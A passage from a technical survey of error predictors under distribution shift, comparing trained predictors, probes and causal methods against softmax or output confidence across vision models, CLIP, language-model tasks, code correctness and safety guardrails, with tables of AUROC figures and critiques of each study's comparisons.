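The main FD-Shifts results use 64-bit numbers, so this fault doesn't distort the comparison with ConfidNet. In other comparisons, an error predictor for a vision transformer could appear to beat softmax confidence by several points only because the baseline's confidence scores had lost their last digits. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the raw scores to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before applying the softmax function.

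### A predictor trained on ordinary ImageNet

Luo and colleagues took the predictor they had trained with the steep slope loss and tested it on three altered versions of the ImageNet validation images. One version used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another image. The second used an adversarial attack, which makes changes calculated to mislead the classifier. The third was heavily out of focus. Neither the base model, a ViT-B/16, nor the predictor had any further training.

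The last column of the table is calculated from the shares of right and wrong outputs that the steep slope predictor accepted at its default cut-off. All values are percentages.

| Validation images | Base model's accuracy | AUROC, steep slope loss | AUROC, TCP regression | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9 | 73.68 | 60.14 | 11.9 |
| Stylised | 15.9 | 67.68 | 57.29 | 69.0 |
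| Adversarial | about 6 | 65.36 | 55.81 | 93.0 |
| Heavily blurred | 31.8 | 64.34 | 54.27 | 63.3 |

The steep slope predictor stayed about ten points ahead of TCP regression on every version, and its ranking remained better than chance. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that it consistently separates right outputs from wrong ones in unfamiliar domains. But it would have been of little use as a safeguard, because at the default cut-off most of the outputs it accepted on each altered version were wrong. Moving the cut-off to accept 95% of the correct outputs on blurred images would also let through 90% of the errors. Of the accepted outputs, 67% would then be wrong, compared with 68% if every output were accepted.

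The cut-off also had different effects on different versions of the images. On stylised images, the predictor accepted only 44% of the correct outputs, down from 88% on ordinary images, but caught 81% of the errors, up from 38%. On adversarial images, it accepted most of the correct outputs, as on ordinary images, but caught only 24% of the errors. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown that the adversarial images were the most dangerous.

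Luo and colleagues give no figures for softmax confidence on these images either. Their comparison shows that one trained predictor declined from a better starting point than another, but it doesn't show that either predictor was worth using instead of the base model's own confidence.

### Loss-prediction heads on unseen datasets

A loss predictor for images is usually a small network, or head, on top of the base model's features. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) proposed pretraining such heads. They wrote that the estimates from loss prediction transfer well, citing their own 2023 work.

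Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, found much poorer transfer with heads of this type, including ConfidNet's, on CLIP. They trained the heads on CC12M, a large set of captioned images, where CLIP's task is to match each image to its caption. They then tested the heads, with no further training, on 12 classification datasets, from pets to satellite images. At a 95% true positive rate, the heads had an average false positive rate of 89.1%, compared with 70.5% for softmax confidence. Random scores would give 95%. The heads did worse than softmax confidence on all 12 datasets.

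Even on new images from CC12M, the heads' AUROC was 74.4%, compared with 88.8% for softmax confidence, so unfamiliar images are only part of the difficulty. CLIP labels an image with a phrase from a list the user supplies, so its chance of error depends on the list as well as the image. A photograph of a husky is easy to label if the other choices are "cat" and "ship", but harder if they include "Eskimo dog". The heads receive only the image, so they give the photograph the same score in both cases.

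Lafon and colleagues' own predictor, ViLU, also receives the embedding of the phrase CLIP chose and a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all the phrases. It learns from the failure label with cross-entropy. When they trained and tested it on the same datasets, its false positive rate averaged about 30%, against about 57% for the image-only heads and 71% for softmax confidence. When they trained it only on CC12M, the average rose to 68.6%, less than two points better than softmax confidence. By their figures, it did worse than softmax confidence on four of the 12 datasets. On photographs of car models, for instance, its false positive rate was 84.1%, against 73.4% for softmax confidence. Lafon and colleagues nevertheless write that it consistently outperformed softmax confidence on all 12.

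A predictor with the right inputs can therefore learn a lot about CLIP's errors on a particular dataset, but here almost all of that advantage disappeared without labels from the dataset. Some of the drop may come from the change of task, since matching captions is different from choosing among fixed class names.

### A 2026 retest on altered images

In *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained ViLU on ordinary ImageNet or CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the same classification task with altered images. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as cartoons, and ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain corrupted images. The table gives AUROC in percent.

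| Training images | Test images | Softmax confidence | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 80.8 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-C | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 83.8 | 95.0 |

On ImageNet, ViLU's lead of almost nine points disappears on the renditions and shrinks to about one point on the corrupted images. But on CIFAR-10, its lead grows under corruption, as ConfidNet's did in FD-Shifts. These results suggest that corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a common test, can overstate how well a predictor will handle larger and more varied data.

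A harder task doesn't explain the fall on ImageNet-R, because CLIP was more accurate on the renditions than on ordinary ImageNet (74.3% compared with 66.7%). Zhou and colleagues show that ViLU tends to give cartoons of a lynx high uncertainty whether or not CLIP labels them correctly, so it appears to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of error.

These figures warrant caution. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their ImageNet-C results for two other scores are identical to those for ordinary ImageNet, which looks like a copying mistake. The main tests in both studies use a small version of CLIP, a 2021 model, so newer vision models may behave differently.

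Robots don't always make errors in unfamiliar conditions either. The predictor in *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tracks a robot's actions as well as its inputs, and it forecast failures with an AUROC of 0.85 on runs under shifted conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probe stayed within its limits on missed failures and false alarms in up to 86% of test runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

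## Tests on language models facing new tasks

For a language model, distribution shift often means a new kind of question. Suppose a hospital grades a few thousand of its model's answers about drugs, trains an error predictor on the grades, and then uses the predictor on questions about insurance rules. The topic has changed, but the model still answers by recalling facts. If staff start asking the model to calculate doses, the skill it needs has changed too. The format can also change, such as from multiple choice to free text, and so can the programming language if the model writes code.

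Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added an extra output to a language model and trained it to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model knows the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". These estimates carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were poorly calibrated. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall, but fail between dissimilar ones. According to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness rather than one.

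### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested transfer on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their probe uses a model's activations at the last token of the question, before the answer begins. They averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, which gives a point μ₁, and over those it got wrong, which gives μ₀. With w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations h scores

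(h − μ)·w / |w|

The score is positive if the activations lie on the "correct" side of the midpoint. The only choice that needs tuning is the layer.

The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three were factual, covering the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The other two were simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. One baseline was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model stated when asked. The other was a logistic regression on an outside model's embedding of the question, also trained on TriviaQA. The table averages AUROC over the six models.

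| Test questions | Probe | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The embedding predicts errors slightly better than the probe on familiar trivia, but its performance drops much more on new topics. It may have learned which trivia subjects a model often gets wrong, which is of little use for a list of cities. The probe's AUROC is higher on cities than on trivia, probably because cities ranging from capitals to small towns are easy to sort by how well known they are.

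These averages include cases where the probe did worse than another method. On gold medals, the probe scored 0.586 for Qwen 2.5 7B, below the embedding's 0.622. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835. The paper's text reports a lead of 10 to 22 points over the best baseline on birth years, but its table shows 6 to 12.

The probe fails to transfer to GSM8K, where it scored between 0.499 and 0.601, but it does well on sums such as 5 plus 2. Arithmetic itself therefore can't be the obstacle, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions in the activations. A model can recall the answer to a simple sum much as it recalls a capital city, while a story problem takes several steps. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they mostly answered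 without working through the steps.

Probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset, so the activations do contain information about errors on GSM8K. The trivia probe relies on other information in the activations. Training it on more trivia did not help. With 2,560 graded answers, it matched the results from all 48,540, and its performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size.

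None of these comparisons includes the model's own output probabilities. The probe outperforms a question embedding, which shows that the activations contain information that transfers between factual topics. But a hospital would also need to know whether the probe outperforms the confidence that the hospital can already compute from the output probabilities.

### Directions that differ by task

Armstrong and colleagues studied transfer with even less training data. They took 50 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test and recorded the activations for each question followed by each of its possible answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right answer. They then averaged these differences over all the questions to get a direction. A candidate answer's score is the projection of its activations onto that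 direction.

The score was mostly used to choose among listed answers. On ARC, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's text. The transfer tests measured the change in accuracy from choosing answers by the score instead of by that probability. For the same model, the direction fitted to ARC raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on biology questions and 13.5 on world history. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it added 4.8 points, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA added 41.5. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 points.

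The HellaSwag result may be due more to the method than to transfer, because directions fitted to HellaSwag itself also lowered accuracy for two of the three models tested.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. Their results don't support this explanation well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between any two of the ARC, biology and TruthfulQA directions was below 0.16, yet the ARC direction helped greatly with biology and only slightly with TruthfulQA. A small cosine evidently doesn't rule out good transfer. Directions estimated from 50 examples contain a lot of noise, which lowers the cosine between them even if they share a useful component.

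The benefit disappeared when the answer format changed. The researchers had a model write five free-text answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute this to the longer, more varied answers. That is plausible, but the topic also changed, and they didn't test a direction fitted to free-text answers.

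### Predictors based on what causes an answer

An ordinary probe can use any pattern that correlates with correct answers in the training data, even if the pattern plays no part in producing those answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) restricts the predictor to activations that cause the model's answer, on the theory that these stay informative when irrelevant features of the prompt change.

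One task, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A model can check separately whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answer "yes" if both are true. Earlier interpretability research had found that a language model solves the task this way. The first step is to locate where Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main base model, stores the result of a check.

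Suppose prompt A asks whether an $8 item costs between $5 and $9, and prompt B asks the same about a $12 item. The answers are "yes" and "no", and B fails only the upper check. The researchers run the model on both prompts and copy part of B's activations into A. If that part stores the result of the upper check, the model's answer to A should change to "no". A training procedure searches for the directions in activation space where such swaps most often have the expected effect. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, the altered activations are

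h = (I − QᵀQ)h_A + QᵀQh_B

so A keeps everything outside the chosen directions and takes B's values along them.

*Counterfactual simulation* uses these swaps to score a new output. Suppose a prompt gives its prices in lira. The researchers copy the activations that store the result of the check from this prompt into several dollar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is how reliably, on average across the swaps, the model then gives the answer that the two-check explanation predicts. If the unfamiliar currency disrupted the comparison, the copied activations won't have their usual effect and the score will be low.

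*Value probing* takes less computation. A small classifier learns to tell from the chosen directions whether a check came out true or false, and its confidence becomes the score. An intermediate reading suggests that the model didn't complete the check properly. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, so both are useful when errors are scarce.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, each with two kinds of altered prompt. In IOI, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. RAVEL tests factual recall, and UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction. For each task, the table gives AUROC before and after one of the two changes. Output confidence is based on the probabilities of the first tokens in the answer.

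| Task and change | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
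| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe, a linear probe on the prompt's last token, dropped below 0.7 on four of the five tasks. Counterfactual simulation did much better, with the best score in eight of the ten tests. One exception was UnlearnHP with longer prompts, where confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86. Value probing did worse than the ordinary probe on all five tasks before the shift, and also on RAVEL after the shift.

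Some of the gain comes from the probe's location. When the researchers placed an ordinary probe trained on failure labels where the causal variable is stored, its AUROC on the shifted IOI prompts rose from 0.61 to 0.81, still well below that of counterfactual simulation.

The method depends on having an explanation of how the model solves the task, and IOI is one of the best-understood tasks in interpretability research. On MMLU, where questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, counterfactual simulation had a lower AUROC than output confidence on familiar prompts and led by only four points under shift. It also requires several extra runs of the model for each output. The researchers deliberately changed only details that don't affect how to solve the task, so the same explanation applied before and after. They did not test a change in the task itself, such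 as a move from trivia to mathematics.

### Correct programs and correct verdicts

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both causal methods to code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each problem. Each model then answered "yes" or "no" to whether each of its own programs was correct, without reasoning first. Software tests determined which programs were correct.

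An error predictor can forecast either whether the program is right or whether the model's verdict on the program is right. If the model rejects a faulty program, its verdict is right even though the program is wrong. A developer needs the first forecast to decide which programs to test and the second to decide whether to rely on the model's review.

To test the language shift, the researchers trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on different problems in the other two. The table gives AUROC on the training language and on a new one, averaged over the languages.

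| Predictor | Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Verdict, gpt-oss | Program, Qwen3-Coder | Program, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| Value probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.820 → 0.710 |

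The causal methods had a clear advantage only on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. On these, the value probe beat the best non-causal method for each language pair by an average of 0.042 AUROC, with a 95% margin of 0.021. Counterfactual simulation had the same mean AUROC, but its results varied too much for its lead to be significant. On gpt-oss's verdicts, neither causal method was significantly ahead. On programs, neither beat the best non-causal method for either model, and the value probe was significantly worse for gpt-oss.

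Campos and colleagues tested whether the value probe transfers well because it uses only six directions. On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, random sets of six directions scored 0.48 to 0.61 under language shift, while the causal ones scored 0.70 to 0.75, so the choice of directions matters. But activations that control a verdict don't necessarily carry information about whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping activations along the causal directions changed the verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the value probe based on those directions did no better than one based on random directions.

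The predictors did worse when the benchmark changed. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries. All three predictors trained on LiveCodeBench to forecast Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing and worse than output confidence, which scored 0.55.

The way Qwen3-Coder judges its own programs probably explains this. On the puzzles, it accepted 58% of its programs, and 55% passed the tests. On the practical tasks, it accepted 72%, but only 40% passed. Combined with the reported accuracy of its verdicts, these figures imply that a "yes" was right about 76% of the time on the puzzles and 46% on the practical tasks, while a "no" was right about 74% of the time on both. A predictor that learned from the puzzles to treat a firm "yes" as a sign of correctness would therefore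 rank many faulty programs on the practical tasks as most likely to be correct.

In the other direction, the two causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, but output confidence scored 0.67 without any training. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

Forecasts of program correctness transferred better between benchmarks, but the trained predictors did little or no better than confidence. When trained on puzzles and tested on practical tasks, the best predictor for Qwen3-Coder scored 0.656, compared with 0.650 for confidence. In the other direction, both scored 0.815.

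#### Hard problems and faulty programs

AUROC can make these predictors look better at finding faulty programs than they are. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine are right for the first problem but only one for the second. A predictor gives every program for the first problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the second a score of 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong program, the right program scores higher in 81, the two tie in 18, and the wrong program scores higher in one, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Yet its scores don't distinguish right programs from wrong ones for the same problem.

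Campos and colleagues also computed AUROC within each problem. For program correctness under language shift, it was only 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs. On familiar languages, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations before it had written any code scored 0.891, about the same as a probe that had the finished program (0.886). These predictors can help a developer decide which problems need checking, but they help little in choosing among several programs for the same problem. Di Cicco's code probe also runs before the model writes anything, so it has the same limit.

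### Errors in reading the prompt

Some errors are failures to use information in the prompt, and these make another kind of predictor possible. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave language models eight pairs of a name and a task, followed by 64 random tokens, then asked which task belonged to one of the names. The pairs changed on every trial, so the models couldn't rely on facts from their training.

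The probe is trained to predict the correct task from the activations, not whether the model will fail. If the probe and the model agree on the task, the confidence score is the probe's own confidence. If they disagree, the score is the negative of that confidence. For example, if the probe picks "paint" with a probability of 0.8 and the model's answer is "sweep", the score is −0.8. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better at forecasting errors than the model's.

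Across 16 models on familiar trials, the signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest raw scores. It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the model's output probabilities (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078).

Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and changed one feature of the trials at a time: the words, the style of the distracting text, or its amount. The probes' lead over the model's confidence averaged 0.100 (interval 0.065 to 0.136) and was positive for every model under each change. The same six models had an average lead of 0.120 on familiar trials, so the changes reduced it slightly, even though 0.100 is higher than the earlier figure of 0.079. When two features changed at once, the average lead fell to 0.074, and OLMoE-1B-7B's lead became negative, at −0.081 and −0.149.

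The shift tests don't include entropy, the baseline that nearly matched the score on familiar trials. They also report only differences from the model's confidence, so both scores could have become much worse without affecting the result. It is also unclear how a probe trained to choose from a fixed list of words handles words outside that list.

### Safety classifiers on unseen datasets

Companies often place a safety classifier, or guardrail, in front of a language model to flag harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model. Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading what users write, and so from grading the classifier's decisions in use. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) instead used public data to train error predictors for three open guardrails. It held out each of 13 datasets in turn, so a predictor was always tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The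 predictor received only the text and the guardrail's decision.

The most accurate predictor was GPT-5.4, a large language model, with ten graded examples in its prompt. It correctly judged whether the guardrail Granite Guardian had made the right decision 84% of the time. Assuming that every decision was right would have scored 58%. For the other two guardrails, the best versions of this predictor scored 79% and 83%, while the same assumption would have scored 68% and 69%.

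Because there are only two labels, reversing every decision that GPT-5.4 called wrong would give a guardrail with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 is far larger than Granite Guardian, which has two billion parameters, and it may simply have classified the texts itself. Faulkner and colleagues compare its accuracy only with that of always trusting the original decision, and not with the more natural baseline of GPT-5.4 used directly as a guardrail.

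The cheaper predictors output a probability, so they can rank decisions. A fine-tuned Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on the held-out datasets, depending on the guardrail. It was poorly calibrated, and its stated probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 21 to 23 percentage points. When at most 10% of accepted decisions could be wrong, the best predictor for each guardrail could accept 24% to 36% of decisions.

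The guardrails' decisions alone may explain part of this ranking. They missed 46% to 59% of harmful texts but wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so a "flag" is usually more reliable than a "pass". If a held-out dataset contains only harmful texts, a guardrail is right exactly when it flags. A predictor that rates every flag as more likely to be correct than any pass then has a perfect AUROC without using the text. That rule would have been a useful baseline, as would the guardrails' own confidence, which the researchers could have computed because all three models are open.

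### How far predictors carry over

In three of these studies, a trained predictor can be compared with output confidence both before and after a shift. The table gives the predictor's AUROC minus that of output confidence, averaged over the models and tests in each study. The predictor is the signed score for the name-and-task trials and an ordinary probe in the other rows. The rows are ordered roughly from the smallest shift to the largest.

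| What changed | Lead on familiar data | Lead after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the name-and-task trials | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Two features of the name-and-task trials | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Details of the prompt in Huang and colleagues' five tasks | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Programming language, forecasting verdicts | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Programming language, forecasting program correctness | +0.14 | +0.02 |
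| Benchmark, forecasting verdicts | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Benchmark, forecasting program correctness | +0.04 | −0.05 |

The lead shrinks in every row, and a change of benchmark reverses it. But distance alone doesn't explain how well probes transfer, since a new currency sign or a reworded prompt harmed ordinary probes more than a new programming language did. Huang and colleagues chose changes that clearly lowered the model's accuracy, and their prompts came from fixed templates, so the probes may have learned many patterns that held for only one template. TriviaQA's questions are much more varied, and the probe trained on them carried over to several new topics.

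How well a predictor works on new tasks also seems to depend on what it learns. The signed score and counterfactual simulation both test whether the model's answer fits a particular computation, and both continued to work well when that computation stayed the same. An ordinary probe instead learns which activations accompanied errors in one dataset. But the causal methods failed on Qwen3-Coder when the tasks changed from puzzles to practical ones, so avoiding failure labels isn't enough to make a predictor work on new tasks.

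The most favourable results also come from the weakest comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare against output probabilities, and CorrectGuard has no confidence baseline at all. Confidence is a demanding baseline under shift because it is not trained on the earlier tasks. In the code tests, its score fell by less than 0.01 when the programming language changed. For gpt-oss's verdicts, however, confidence barely beat guessing on both familiar and unfamiliar languages, and the ordinary probe kept a lead of 0.13.

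## Training error predictors for shifted data

Engineers who expect the data to change can prepare an error predictor for the shift. They can restrict it to activations that cause the base model's answer, though this failed when coding tasks changed from puzzles to practical problems. They can also change the predictor's training data, give it extra inputs or retrain the base model.

### Training on a known shift

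The most direct method is to include some shifted data in the predictor's training set. Engineers can't know which shift will come, so those data have to come from a different one. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested whether this helps. For their base model, they trained BERT, an early language model, on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out words from a supplied passage. Five other question sets, with passages from sources such as news articles and web search results, served as outside domains. In each of 20 pairings, one outside set was available to train the predictor and another appeared only in the test.

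The error predictor, called a calibrator, is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the base model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from the known outside set, then tested on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from the unknown set. The table gives coverage in percent when 80% or 90% of the accepted answers must be right.

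| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Softmax confidence, base model also trained on the known outside set | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the known outside set | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Answer's probability averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5 | 29.6 |
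| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The error predictor raised coverage at 80% accuracy by almost eight points, but only 2.4 of those points came from the outside data. Training a predictor on the same number of questions from SQuAD alone produced the rest of the gain. Dropout averaging, which uses no outside data, did slightly better than either predictor but takes 30 times as much computation. A predictor that used the dropout probabilities as inputs reached 60.0% coverage with the outside data and 58.4% without it.

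Much of what the predictor learns seems to be the difference between domains. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, the base model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on questions from outside SQuAD, so a single cut-off accepts too many answers to the outside questions. Passage length helps to tell the domains apart, and without it the predictor's coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When Kamath and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on SQuAD questions, or only on outside ones, its advantage over softmax confidence almost disappeared. A hospital could expect a predictor like this to give lower scores to a model's readings of scans from unfamiliar machines, but not necessarily to identify which of those readings are wrong.

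The method assumes that the future shift resembles the known one. Training on TriviaQA helped with SearchQA and vice versa, and both use passages from web searches. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training on many known shifts makes the method less dependent on a single resemblance. CorrectGuard's error predictors for safety classifiers were trained on 12 datasets at a time, but they were still poorly calibrated on the thirteenth.

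### Artificially produced errors

An engineer who has no shifted data can damage familiar inputs until the base model fails on them. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues did this in *Triggering Failures* (2021) for SegNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Their error predictor, ObsNet, starts as a copy of SegNet. It receives the image and the activations from several of SegNet's layers, and outputs a probability of error for every pixel.

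SegNet stays frozen during training. For each training image x, the method picks a region of random shape and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect SegNet's loss L. It then changes the pixels inside the region in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇L) · Ω

Here ε is the size of the change, and Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. SegNet labels the altered image, and comparing its output with the correct labels gives a failure label for every pixel. ObsNet trains on these failure labels with cross-entropy. This provides errors to train on even when SegNet makes few errors on ordinary training images. The images are altered only during training.

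The tests used street scenes containing objects that were not in the training data. The researchers pasted animals into CamVid images. StreetHazards has computer-generated scenes with objects such as dinosaurs, and BDD Anomaly has real photographs with motorcycles and trains. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Confidence score | CamVid with animals | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
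| Softmax confidence | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| ConfidNet | 85.1 | 90.3 | 81.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| ObsNet, ordinary training images | 89.1 | 89.7 | 81.7 |
| ObsNet, altered training images | 90.9 | 92.7 | 82.8 |

The artificial errors improved ObsNet by one to three points on all three datasets, but it already had most of its lead over softmax confidence without them. The activations matter more. Removing the connections to SegNet's inner layers lowered ObsNet's AUROC on CamVid from 89.1% to 74.4%. ObsNet is only slightly ahead of Monte Carlo dropout but runs 21 times as fast.

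These figures probably count every mislabelled pixel, although Besnier and colleagues present the task as finding unfamiliar objects. On BDD Anomaly, a method that barely beat guessing had an area under the precision-recall curve of 88.0%. That is close to SegNet's accuracy of 87.0%, as one would expect if the positive class were all correctly labelled pixels. The table therefore can't show how much the artificial errors helped in finding unfamiliar objects.

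*Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested that more directly, by measuring how well ObsNet detected the unfamiliar objects when paired with a different base model. Training on the locally altered images raised AUROC by only 0.4 points on StreetHazards and 0.5 on BDD Anomaly. Training on artificially generated scenes that contained outliers raised it by 1.3 points on StreetHazards, to 96.3%, and by 9.2 points on BDD Anomaly, to 96.9%.

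Artificial errors are useful only if they affect the base model's activations much as real errors will. In the CamVid tests, altering every pixel of an image instead of one region improved AUROC by at most half a point. An engineer therefore has to guess what form the shift will take without any examples of it. Training with a patch that represents an unknown animal may not prepare the predictor well for fog, which covers the whole scene.

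The researchers also tried using the altered images to make the base model itself more robust, but this lowered SegNet's accuracy on CamVid from 81.8% to 73.9%, a drop that a separate predictor avoids.

### Signals of unfamiliarity

ObsNet has to detect unfamiliar inputs from activations. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measures unfamiliarity separately and gives the results to the error predictor. Its two measures are the density of the training data around the new input and the variance among the outputs of several plausible models. The predictor learns from held-out examples how large the base model's loss tends to be at each combination of density and variance.

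DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part of the expected loss that more data or a better model could remove, while *aleatoric uncertainty* is the part that comes from noise. If e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) the estimated noise, DEUP's estimate of the epistemic part is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Suppose a model predicts the effect of drug combinations in a laboratory test, and three tests of combination A give the invented results 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 6. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 8, and dividing by one less than the number of tests gives a variance of 4. If this mean and variance are exact and the model predicts 9, its expected squared error e is 4 + (9 − 6)² = 13. The variance a accounts for 4 of this, and u is the remaining 9. For combination B, suppose the true mean is 10, the variance is 16 and the model predicts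 10. Then e and a are both 16, and u is 0.

A laboratory choosing what to test next should use u and pick A, because no amount of data would improve the prediction for B. A hospital that wants to withhold unreliable predictions should use e and withhold the prediction for B first, because subtracting the noise would make it more willing to release predictions that are often wrong for reasons nobody can fix.

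Estimates of u are also harder to check. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth" to compare an estimate with. Estimates of e can be checked, because their target is a loss that anyone with the correct label can calculate. When the noise is unknown, Lahlou and colleagues set a to zero, which leaves an ordinary loss predictor with unusual inputs.

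They did this in their image test, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the base model. To get unfamiliar inputs without outside data, they divided the training classes into groups, trained a model on all but one group, and recorded its losses on the held-out classes. This resembles cross-fitting, except that the held-out part contains new classes instead of a random sample. The correct target for an image from a new class was "no" for every known class, so confidently assigning the image to a known class produced a large loss.

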